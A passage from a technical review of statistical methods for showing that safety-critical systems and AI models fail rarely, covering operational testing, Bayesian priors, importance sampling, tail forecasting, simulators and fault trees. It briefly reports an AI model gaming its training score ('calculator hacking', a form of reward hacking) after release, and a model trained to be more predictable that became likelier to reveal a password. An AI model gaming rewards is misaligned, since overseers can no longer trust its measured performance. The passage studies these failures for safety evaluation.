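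Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. It requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for less serious events takes less driving because they happen more often. Reported injuries occurred at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do at least as well as human drivers.

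A critic on a system safety mailing list asked why the calculation assumed only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify allowing mass use, whereas a large fleet's record shows whether cars already in use have been safe enough. That record is valuable, but the public bears the risk while it accumulates, and at human drivers' death rate those 8.8 billion miles would include the 96 deaths.

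### Systems that testers can run quickly

The burden is much smaller for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives K inputs per hour in use and testers need R hours to test each one, the expected time to the first failure is approximately

R × K × t / P

where P is the allowed probability of failure in a mission of t hours. Butler and Finelli keep the requirement at 10^-9 for ten hours and assume that a test takes a tenth of a second.

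| Inputs in actual use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubt that this helps much in practice, because a flight control system can't reduce its input rate, and slower systems usually do more work per input. That objection is weaker for many AI models. If the hospital's model takes one second per scan, it can process 30,000 scans in about eight hours. The test would take the hospital 29 years because it has to wait for patients, and pooling scans from 30 similar hospitals would reduce the wait to about a year.

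Butler and Finelli's other reservation, that someone has to check each answer, does apply to AI. Checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If two radiologists each spend five minutes on a scan, labelling 30,000 scans takes 5,000 hours of their time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle that judges the outputs had become more important. They also reject a view others had attributed to them, that there is one numerical limit to what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

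Imperfect labels raise the upper bound that a test can place on the failure rate p. If the checkers notice only a share d of the failures, the observed failure rate is d × p, and a test of n cases with no observed failures gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(n × d). With d = 50%, the hospital's 30,000 clean results support only an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000. If the radiologists overlook exactly the bleeds that the model misses, d is zero and the test gives no upper bound.

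The distribution of inputs in the test must also be identical to the distribution in actual use, according to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Test records usually leave this mode out. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there despite a perfect test record.

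The inputs in testing and in use don't have to be identical. If new kinds of input make up a share q of demands and nothing else changes, they can add at most q to the failure probability. The hospital can therefore ignore a kind of scan that makes up 1 in 10,000 bleeds if it claims a failure probability of 1 in 100, but if it claims 1 in 10,000, that kind of scan alone could account for all the failures the claim allows.

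Even when labels and inputs are right, 30,000 demands may be too many to collect. Some sampling methods reduce the number by concentrating tests where failures are likely. An assessor can also use evidence from before the test.

### Counting what was known before the test

Developers of a safety-critical system usually have some reason to think it is safe before they test it in the field. A Bayesian analysis can include that belief, but it ordinarily requires a complete prior distribution, whose exact shape strongly affects the result when there are no failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the reliability claim being assessed.

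Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a result of this kind, which is simple to derive when there are no failures. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability x is at or below an engineering goal ε. The claim is that x is no more than p, a looser limit than ε. After n tests without a failure, each possible x keeps its prior weight multiplied by (1 − x)^n, the chance of a clean test. The worst prior makes the weight below p shrink as much as possible and the weight above p as little as possible:

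1. The share θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean test is least likely at the top of that range, so the worst prior puts all of θ at ε.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. It does most damage just above p, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible.

The confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives approximately

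n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

For a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, with a goal of 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 10% | 57,100 |

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to Kalra and Paddock's example of cars, with the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

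Most of the final confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the prior. The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and the driving only has to raise them to 19 to 1, roughly double. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% confidence could come from a simple, separately verified subsystem that stops the car safely when the main software fails. A good record with earlier products is weaker support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next.

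The advantage also disappears once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below that of human drivers requires about 5 billion miles with classical statistics, but 79 billion with the conservative method, even with 90% prior confidence. The worst prior now puts that 90% at the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, because a car that safe would almost never have caused 43 deaths. Zhao and colleagues set this lowest rate at 10^-15 per mile. Raising it to 10^-12 reduces the requirement to about 45 billion miles under their formula, so an assessor has to justify the lowest rate as well as the 90%.

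### When a clean record is too long

All these calculations assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that lets the assessor doubt this. One parameter is the failure probability x, and another is the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. When the second is 100%, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of passing them all is 1 − x however many there are. A system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests.

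They found that even a 5% belief in such dependence changes the conclusion. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A simplified version of the earlier example has the same pattern. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system meets the goal of 1 in 100,000, but sees a 1% chance that the system is unsafe and the test can't reveal its failures.

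| Tests, all passed | Worst-case confidence in "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|
| 8,300 | 94% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 300,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 38% |

Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about five times in 500,000. The likelier explanation for the clean record is now that the test can't reveal failures. Salako and Zhao mention that the test demands could have been unrepresentatively easy or the oracle could have been wrong. The hospital could check for both by planting known difficult bleeds among its test scans and having other specialists review a sample of the labels.

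### Reusing evidence from an earlier version

Suppose version A of a model has a long record without failure, and its developer releases version B. The developer can count A's full record as evidence for B only if B's failure probability is certainly no higher than A's. Zhao and colleagues use φ for the assessor's confidence that it is no higher, and calculate how many miles B must drive when A has driven 69 million without a death.

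| Confidence that B is no worse than A | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that A originally needed because the calculation gives B no prior of its own, so all the confidence in B has to come from the comparison with A. If the assessor has independent reasons to trust B, a fresh assessment could require less driving. A longer record for A eventually stops helping, because it may mean only that A was exceptionally good and B is worse.

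Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, include a prior for the new situation. They consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. That figure is only a rough guide, because the worst-case confidence they report seems too high. For 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios they report 90%, but a prior that meets all their stated conditions gives 85%. They leave software updates to future work.

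Justifying φ is the hard part for a new version of an AI model. The new version may correct many common errors but introduce a few rare ones, so a higher average score is not enough. Comparing B's outputs directly with A's gives better evidence. When both give the same output for an input, they are either both right or both wrong, so B's failure probability is at most A's plus the probability that B's output differs from A's and is wrong.

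This comparison saves much of the labelling. The hospital can run both versions on 30,000 new scans and ask radiologists to read only those on which the two disagree. The 30,000 have to be scans with bleeds, because the claim is about missed bleeds, but records of later diagnoses may identify those patients without anyone rereading the images. If B misses no bleed that A had flagged, its miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 above A's, with 95% confidence. Adding A's own 95% bound gives a limit for B that holds with at least 90% confidence. But if A was tested on only 1,100 bleeds and missed 11, its bound is still 1.65%, and the comparison cannot bring B's limit below that.

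## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million and receives a million queries a day. On average it gives one dangerous answer a day. Some days have none and others have several, and the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Testers need about 3 million queries without a failure to show by ordinary sampling that a model's failure rate is below one in a million. They need about 100 million to estimate a rate of that size with a standard error of 10% of its value. Most testers can't check that many answers, so they use methods that get more information from each test. They can concentrate tests where failures are likely, extrapolate from near misses, or run dangerous situations in a simulator. These methods replace some testing with assumptions, and a wrong assumption can cause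 testers to miss the most important failures.

### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws tests from a distribution that produces failures more often than actual use does, then corrects for the difference. As before, P(x) is the probability of demand x in actual use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Q(x) is the probability of x in the test. Each test receives a weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), called the likelihood ratio. The estimate from N tests is

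p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(x_i) · F(x_i)

Its average over many repeated tests equals the true failure probability, because Q cancels:

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x) = Σ P(x) · F(x) = p

This makes the estimate unbiased, provided that the test can produce every demand on which the system could fail in use.

Suppose 0.1% of the hospital's bleeds are tiny, and a future model misses 5% of the tiny ones and none of the others. Its miss rate is 0.1% × 5%, or 5 in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 bleeds would contain half a miss on average. If the hospital instead draws half of its 10,000 test scans from an archive of tiny bleeds, each tiny bleed has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of about 2. The model misses about 250 of the 5,000 tiny bleeds, so the estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 10,000, again 5 in 100,000. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate. Random sampling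 would need about 5 million bleeds to be as precise.

Suppose the model also misses 1 in 10,000 of the other bleeds, which brings its true miss rate to 15 in 100,000. The test contains only about 5,000 of these bleeds, so there is a 61% chance that it shows no misses among them. The hospital would then still calculate a miss rate of 5 in 100,000, a third of the true rate, with a standard error of only 6%. If the model misses one of them, that miss has a weight of 2 and the estimate rises to 25 in 100,000. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error is now 94% of the true rate, worse than the 82% from random sampling.

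Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of tests that fail, and D measures how much the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in actual use. D is 0 in the first version of the hospital example and about 220 in the second. A tester can't reliably estimate D from the test, because the test seldom produces the failures that would reveal the mismatch.

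A common precaution is to draw some of the tests from actual use. If they make up a share λ of the total, no weight can exceed 1/λ. This limits how much a single unexpected failure can change the estimate, but it does not find the missing failures. The hospital could also compare its estimate with a separate random sample. If its estimate of 5 misses in 100,000 were correct, it would expect 1.5 misses among 30,000 random bleeds and would see five or more only 2% of the time. At the true rate of 15 in 100,000, it would see five or more 47% of the time, so this check would reveal the error about half the time.

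### Finding out where failures are common

The hospital could guess that tiny bleeds are difficult, but testers often don't know where a model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called the cross-entropy method to find these failures. The researchers varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. The algorithm starts by sampling all versions equally often. After each batch, it samples the names and numbers that appeared in failures more often.

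Importance sampling works well when failures have a pattern. In three examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a problem. One was the fraction 2/7 in a problem about coloured balls. In one failure, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as importance sampling for the same precision. For another model, the gain rose from about 4-fold with a majority vote over four attempts to 16-fold with sixteen, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the systematic ones. The more precise estimates also separated models that ordinary scores could not. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on a problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

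The algorithm needs some observed failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study, so their speed-ups do not apply to the most reliable models. They also calculated failure rates as if all versions of a problem were equally likely, which they would not be in a real operational profile.

### Rare answers to the same query

A language model can also fail rarely on a single query, because it draws its answer at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a query c leads to a harmful answer:

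p̂(c) = (1/k) Σ [ P(x_i | c) / Q(x_i | c) ] · h(x_i, c)

P is the model under test, and Q is a variant that gives harmful answers more often. The k answers x_i come from Q, and h is 1 if an AI judge classes the answer as harmful. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many.

They also compared five models on 313 harmful requests, using a single answer to each request and then 10,000.

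| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at five harmful answers each, and Phi-4 seems only slightly safer with three. With 10,000 answers per request, the tie disappears and Phi-4 is clearly safer than both. Testing only one answer per request can therefore rank models wrongly. The last column is not a failure rate, and it is very sensitive to errors by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would put 63% of the requests in that column even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

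The comparison with ordinary sampling leaves out requests for which 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so it supports estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires the probability of each answer under both P and Q, so Angell and colleagues assume access to the model's weights, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have.

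Long answers make the variance problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of almost 14,000. Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling in two small language models, on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in the settings that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged about a factor of 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a system meets its target by a small margin.

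### Reaching a failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a chatbot occasionally gets stuck and writes an extremely long answer. If 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and so on for six steps, the probability of passing all six steps is 0.1^6, or one in a million. At each step, the tester keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers and varies them slightly to make the next batch. With 1,000 prompts per step, this takes about 6,000 runs. Random sampling would take a million runs on average to produce one such answer.

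*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting to estimate the probability of excessively long or repetitive answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method required only the models' answers and as few as 200 runs. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often users would get such answers.

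Splitting also needs a score that rises as the system approaches failure. Answer length is a natural score, but a missed bleed may have no equivalent, since a model can confidently clear a scan that contains one. The method can also miss failures that don't pass through the intermediate steps.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. On small language models, their version of splitting reduced this problem and often gave the most accurate estimates. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. The heavier penalty suits a safety claim because an underestimate does more harm there.

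### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

A developer also has to consider queries that nobody has tried yet. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of queries to forecast the highest failure probability in a much larger set. They first estimate each query's own probability p_i of producing the bad behaviour. These probabilities contain useful information even if no answer in the test was bad, because a query with a probability of 0.1% is closer to failure than one at 0.0001%. They then convert each probability into a score:

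ψ_i = −log(−log p_i)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives

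Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose a developer tests 900 queries, and the fitted line passes through a probability of 10^-4 at the tenth-highest query and 10^-3 at the highest. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the highest probability should be about 10^-2.25, or 0.6%, among 9,000 queries and about 10^-1.69, or 2%, among 90,000. The forecast depends heavily on the few points used to fit the line. If the line had ended at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 90,000 queries would have been 6%.

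To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics related to dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in percentage points.

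The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer who wants 95% confidence in an upper limit can accept an underestimate only 5% of the time, so they would still have to add a margin to the forecasts.

Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence. This probability can be calculated directly, but it excludes answers that reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

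The overall risk depends on all the queries, not just the worst one. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Why the forecast can be too low

Angell and colleagues improved the input to the forecast by replacing the fixed sentence with importance sampling estimates for whole answers. Their predictions for unseen queries were accurate, but the task was easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both sets.

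The forecast did worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

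They trace the errors to several causes. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A straight line fitted to a curved tail can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always makes the model fail. About nine such queries would appear among 90,000, but a sample of 900 has a 91% chance of containing none. A line fitted to the scores of other queries can't predict the failures these rare queries cause.

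Forecasts also become less accurate when the kinds of query change. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When they drew the test queries from the mildest type of attack and the later ones from other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Importance sampling works better when the tester can measure the change, because the tester can reweight the results, as with any other test. If tiny bleeds rise from 0.1% to 1% of the hospital's bleeds but are no harder to detect, their weight rises from 0.002 to 0.02, and their contribution to the miss rate rises from 5 to 50 in 100,000.

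Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the fitted line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. Without the safeguard, the forecast in the password game improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

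### Accelerated tests and simulators

Engineers often test a part under more heat or load than it will meet in use, so that it fails sooner, and then calculate how long it would last under normal conditions. Pan and colleagues list three counterparts for AI: a higher rate of use, harder inputs and a harsher environment. A higher rate of use, such as running a year's scans in one night, doesn't change the probability of failure on each demand. Harder inputs and harsher environments raise that probability, so the tester has to convert the result back to normal use. The tester can do this with importance weights if they know how often each condition normally occurs. A test in which 20% of an agent's tool calls fail shows how the agent copes with faults, but estimating its failure rate in normal use also requires knowing how often the tools normally fail.

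Simulators can accelerate testing where real tests would be slow and dangerous. Suppose another vehicle cuts in very close to a self-driving car once every 10,000 miles, and the car hits it one time in 1,000. That is one collision per 10 million miles, so recording 100 collisions on the road would take a billion miles, or 40 million hours at 25 miles per hour. A simulator can run only the cut-ins. Recording 100 collisions would then take 100,000 runs of ten seconds each, or about 280 hours of simulated driving, which is more than 100,000 times less than on the road. Importance sampling could reduce this further by simulating the closest cut-ins more often.

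According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have applied importance sampling and the cross-entropy method to tests of complete self-driving systems. These methods typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model. Other methods only search for dangerous scenarios and do not by themselves give a failure rate. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a method that uses earlier results to choose the next scenario, which can find critical situations in fewer runs than random testing.

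In the cut-in example, the collision rate is the product of a frequency from road data and a collision probability from the simulator, so an error in either changes the result by the same proportion. If the real camera performs worse in rain than the simulated one, the true collision probability might be 3 in 1,000 rather than the simulated 1 in 1,000. More simulated runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Checking a probability of 1 in 1,000 on a test track would take thousands of staged near-collisions. Engineers can more easily compare simulated and track runs on quantities that every run produces, such as the distance at which the car detects the other vehicle and how hard it brakes. Agreement on these quantities supports the simulator only for the conditions they compared.

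*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a language model's behaviour in simulation matched its behaviour after release. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off before one of the model's replies, and had a new model write that reply. AI graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared the predicted rates with those after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores the model. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

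To find the cause of the largest errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own post-release conversations, so that the simulated and real queries came from the same source. These errors mostly remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulator and the live service, such as how software tools behaved. With a perfect simulator, the change in queries would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

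The simulation was most useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed. It predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 11 of all 20 kinds. It also samples conversations as they occur, so it needs as many conversations as an ordinary test to estimate rare failures.

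## From the failure rate of a model to the failure rate of a system

A radiologist at the hospital eventually reads every scan, so a patient whose bleed the model missed may still get treatment. The patient is harmed only if the radiologist also misses the bleed or finds it too late. The hospital therefore needs a failure rate for the whole system, including the people and equipment around the model and the time they have to correct its errors.

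Whether a backup works often depends on how much time it has to act. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps a car in its lane. A driver who is holding the wheel can correct a gentle drift, so one such failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable. But the driver can't correct a sudden, violent turn, so a simple mechanism limits how hard the system can steer. If the car lets the driver look away from the road, engineers can't count on a quick correction, and the components that detect danger have to be much more reliable.

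### Fault trees

A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities approximately add.

In the hospital, the unwanted event is a bleed that nobody finds. Suppose the model misses 2.7% of bleeds, as it would with 40% portable scans, and a radiologist misses 5%. Suppose also that 1 scan in 10,000 gets lost before anyone or anything reads it. The tree then gives

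2.7% × 5% + 0.01% = 0.135% + 0.01% = 0.145%

Engineers can also use the tree in reverse to divide a safety target among the components. Dong and colleagues do this for robots, after a structured search for hazards. Aircraft engineers traditionally include only random hardware failures in the tree and rely on strict development procedures to limit software errors. The tree should include a learned model's failures because some errors remain however carefully its developers work.

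### From a safety target to a requirement on the model

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement for a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. When the network finds one, the system warns the crew. The derivation has five steps:

1. Set the target. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once per 1,000 flight hours.
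2. Divide it. A fault tree gives the sign detector a budget of 4 failures per 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000.
3. Work out the time available. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, three seconds of pilot reaction and the braking that follows take about 66 metres. The camera has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The detector uses 12 images, which fit into that time at ten a second.
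4. Choose a rule for combining the images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12.
5. Solve for the network's miss rate per image, m.

The system misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the misses are independent, the probability is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12

This equals 2 in 10,000 when m is 12.4%. Pai requires m to be at most 10%, which leaves a margin and gives about 1 missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough for a system that must be far more reliable.

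Pai also calculates that the test needs 26,393 independent images, using a very cautious formula that holds for any distribution of errors. With the binomial formula, about 1,500 images would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that a network with a true miss rate of 10% is below the 12.4% limit.

The weak point is the assumption of independence, because consecutive images of a sign look alike. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the requirement is still valid because the formula is used only to set it, not to verify it. However, a network can meet the requirement while the system falls short of its target. Suppose 1% of signs are so dirty that the network misses them in 90% of images, and it misses the other signs in 9% of images. Its average miss rate is 9.8%, which meets the requirement. But the system misses nearly every dirty sign, so it misses about 1% of all signs, about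 50 times the target.

Pai requires tests on realistic image sequences. These tests have to count missed signs as well as missed images. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of missed signs is below 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss. The derivation leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### When two components fail together

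The dirty sign is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail on the same demand for a shared reason, and which can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, with the probabilities from the earlier example (1, 2 and 3 in 1,002), the car fails to brake in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole car to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters, compared with the 1,000 used to test the sensors. But if one encounter in 10,000 happens in rain heavy enough to blind two sensors, the true failure probability is ten times higher.

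The same problem affects the hospital's estimate that the model and the radiologist both miss 0.135% of bleeds. Suppose a fifth of the model's misses are bleeds so faint that the radiologist always misses them too. These make up 0.2 × 2.7% = 0.54% of all bleeds. Among the remaining bleeds, the model misses 2.17% and the radiologist 4.48%, which keeps their overall miss rates at 2.7% and 5%. If these other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

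0.54% + 99.46% × 2.17% × 4.48% = 0.64%

That is almost five times the original estimate. At 20 bleeds a week, between six and seven would go undetected each year instead of one or two. Better reading of ordinary scans would help little. If the radiologist's overall miss rate fell to 2.5% but the faint bleeds stayed just as hard to detect, the joint rate would fall only to 0.58%.

Data from breast screening suggest that software and people find some of the same cases difficult. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) compares cancers that radiologists found at screening with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The software gave its highest score, 10 out of 10, to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening but only 40.0% of the interval cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study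 of Google's system at five British screening services, the software detected 54.1% of all cancers but 25.0% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so these figures do not measure shared mistakes exactly. The software also picked out some cancers that the human readers had missed, which is a benefit.

### The human reader as a component

A person who checks a model's output has a failure rate too, and it may depend on what the model has just shown them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this problem for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A reader makes the final decision, so the system misses a cancer whenever the reader does:

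P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds) + P(reader misses | software misses) × P(software misses)

They illustrate the formula with invented but realistic figures.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software misses | 18% | 90% |

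Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, this would fall only to 18.7%, because the software's marks make little difference to the reader on easy cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1%, although only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Even with perfect software, the reader would miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss an area that the software has correctly marked.

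These figures could change if the software changed. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as they learn to trust a tool. Readers may also perform differently in trials than in practice, because cancers make up a much larger share of cases in trials than in ordinary screening, where the share is under 1%.

The hospital should therefore measure how often radiologists working with the model as usual miss the bleeds that the model missed. In the example, this rate would be 5% if the misses were independent and about 24% if a fifth of the model's misses were also hard for radiologists. Measuring the rate precisely takes a lot of data, because a test of 1,100 bleeds would include only about 30 that the model missed. If radiologists missed 7 of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from 10% to 42%.

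### Voting among three language models

Developers also use additional models as backups. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a majority vote among three language models was more reliable than a single model. The models had to read a page from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

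Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors. The vote kept each hazard statement that a majority of the available models reported. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 20% of demands in use would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several. They estimated each model's failure probability with HIP-LLM, which gives a range of results for different priors, and then calculated the vote's expected reliability.

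| | Runs that failed | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. A developer should therefore compare a voting system with the best single model available rather than with the average of the three.

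The software that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail together with probability Φ, the system's failure probability is

v + (1 − v) × Φ

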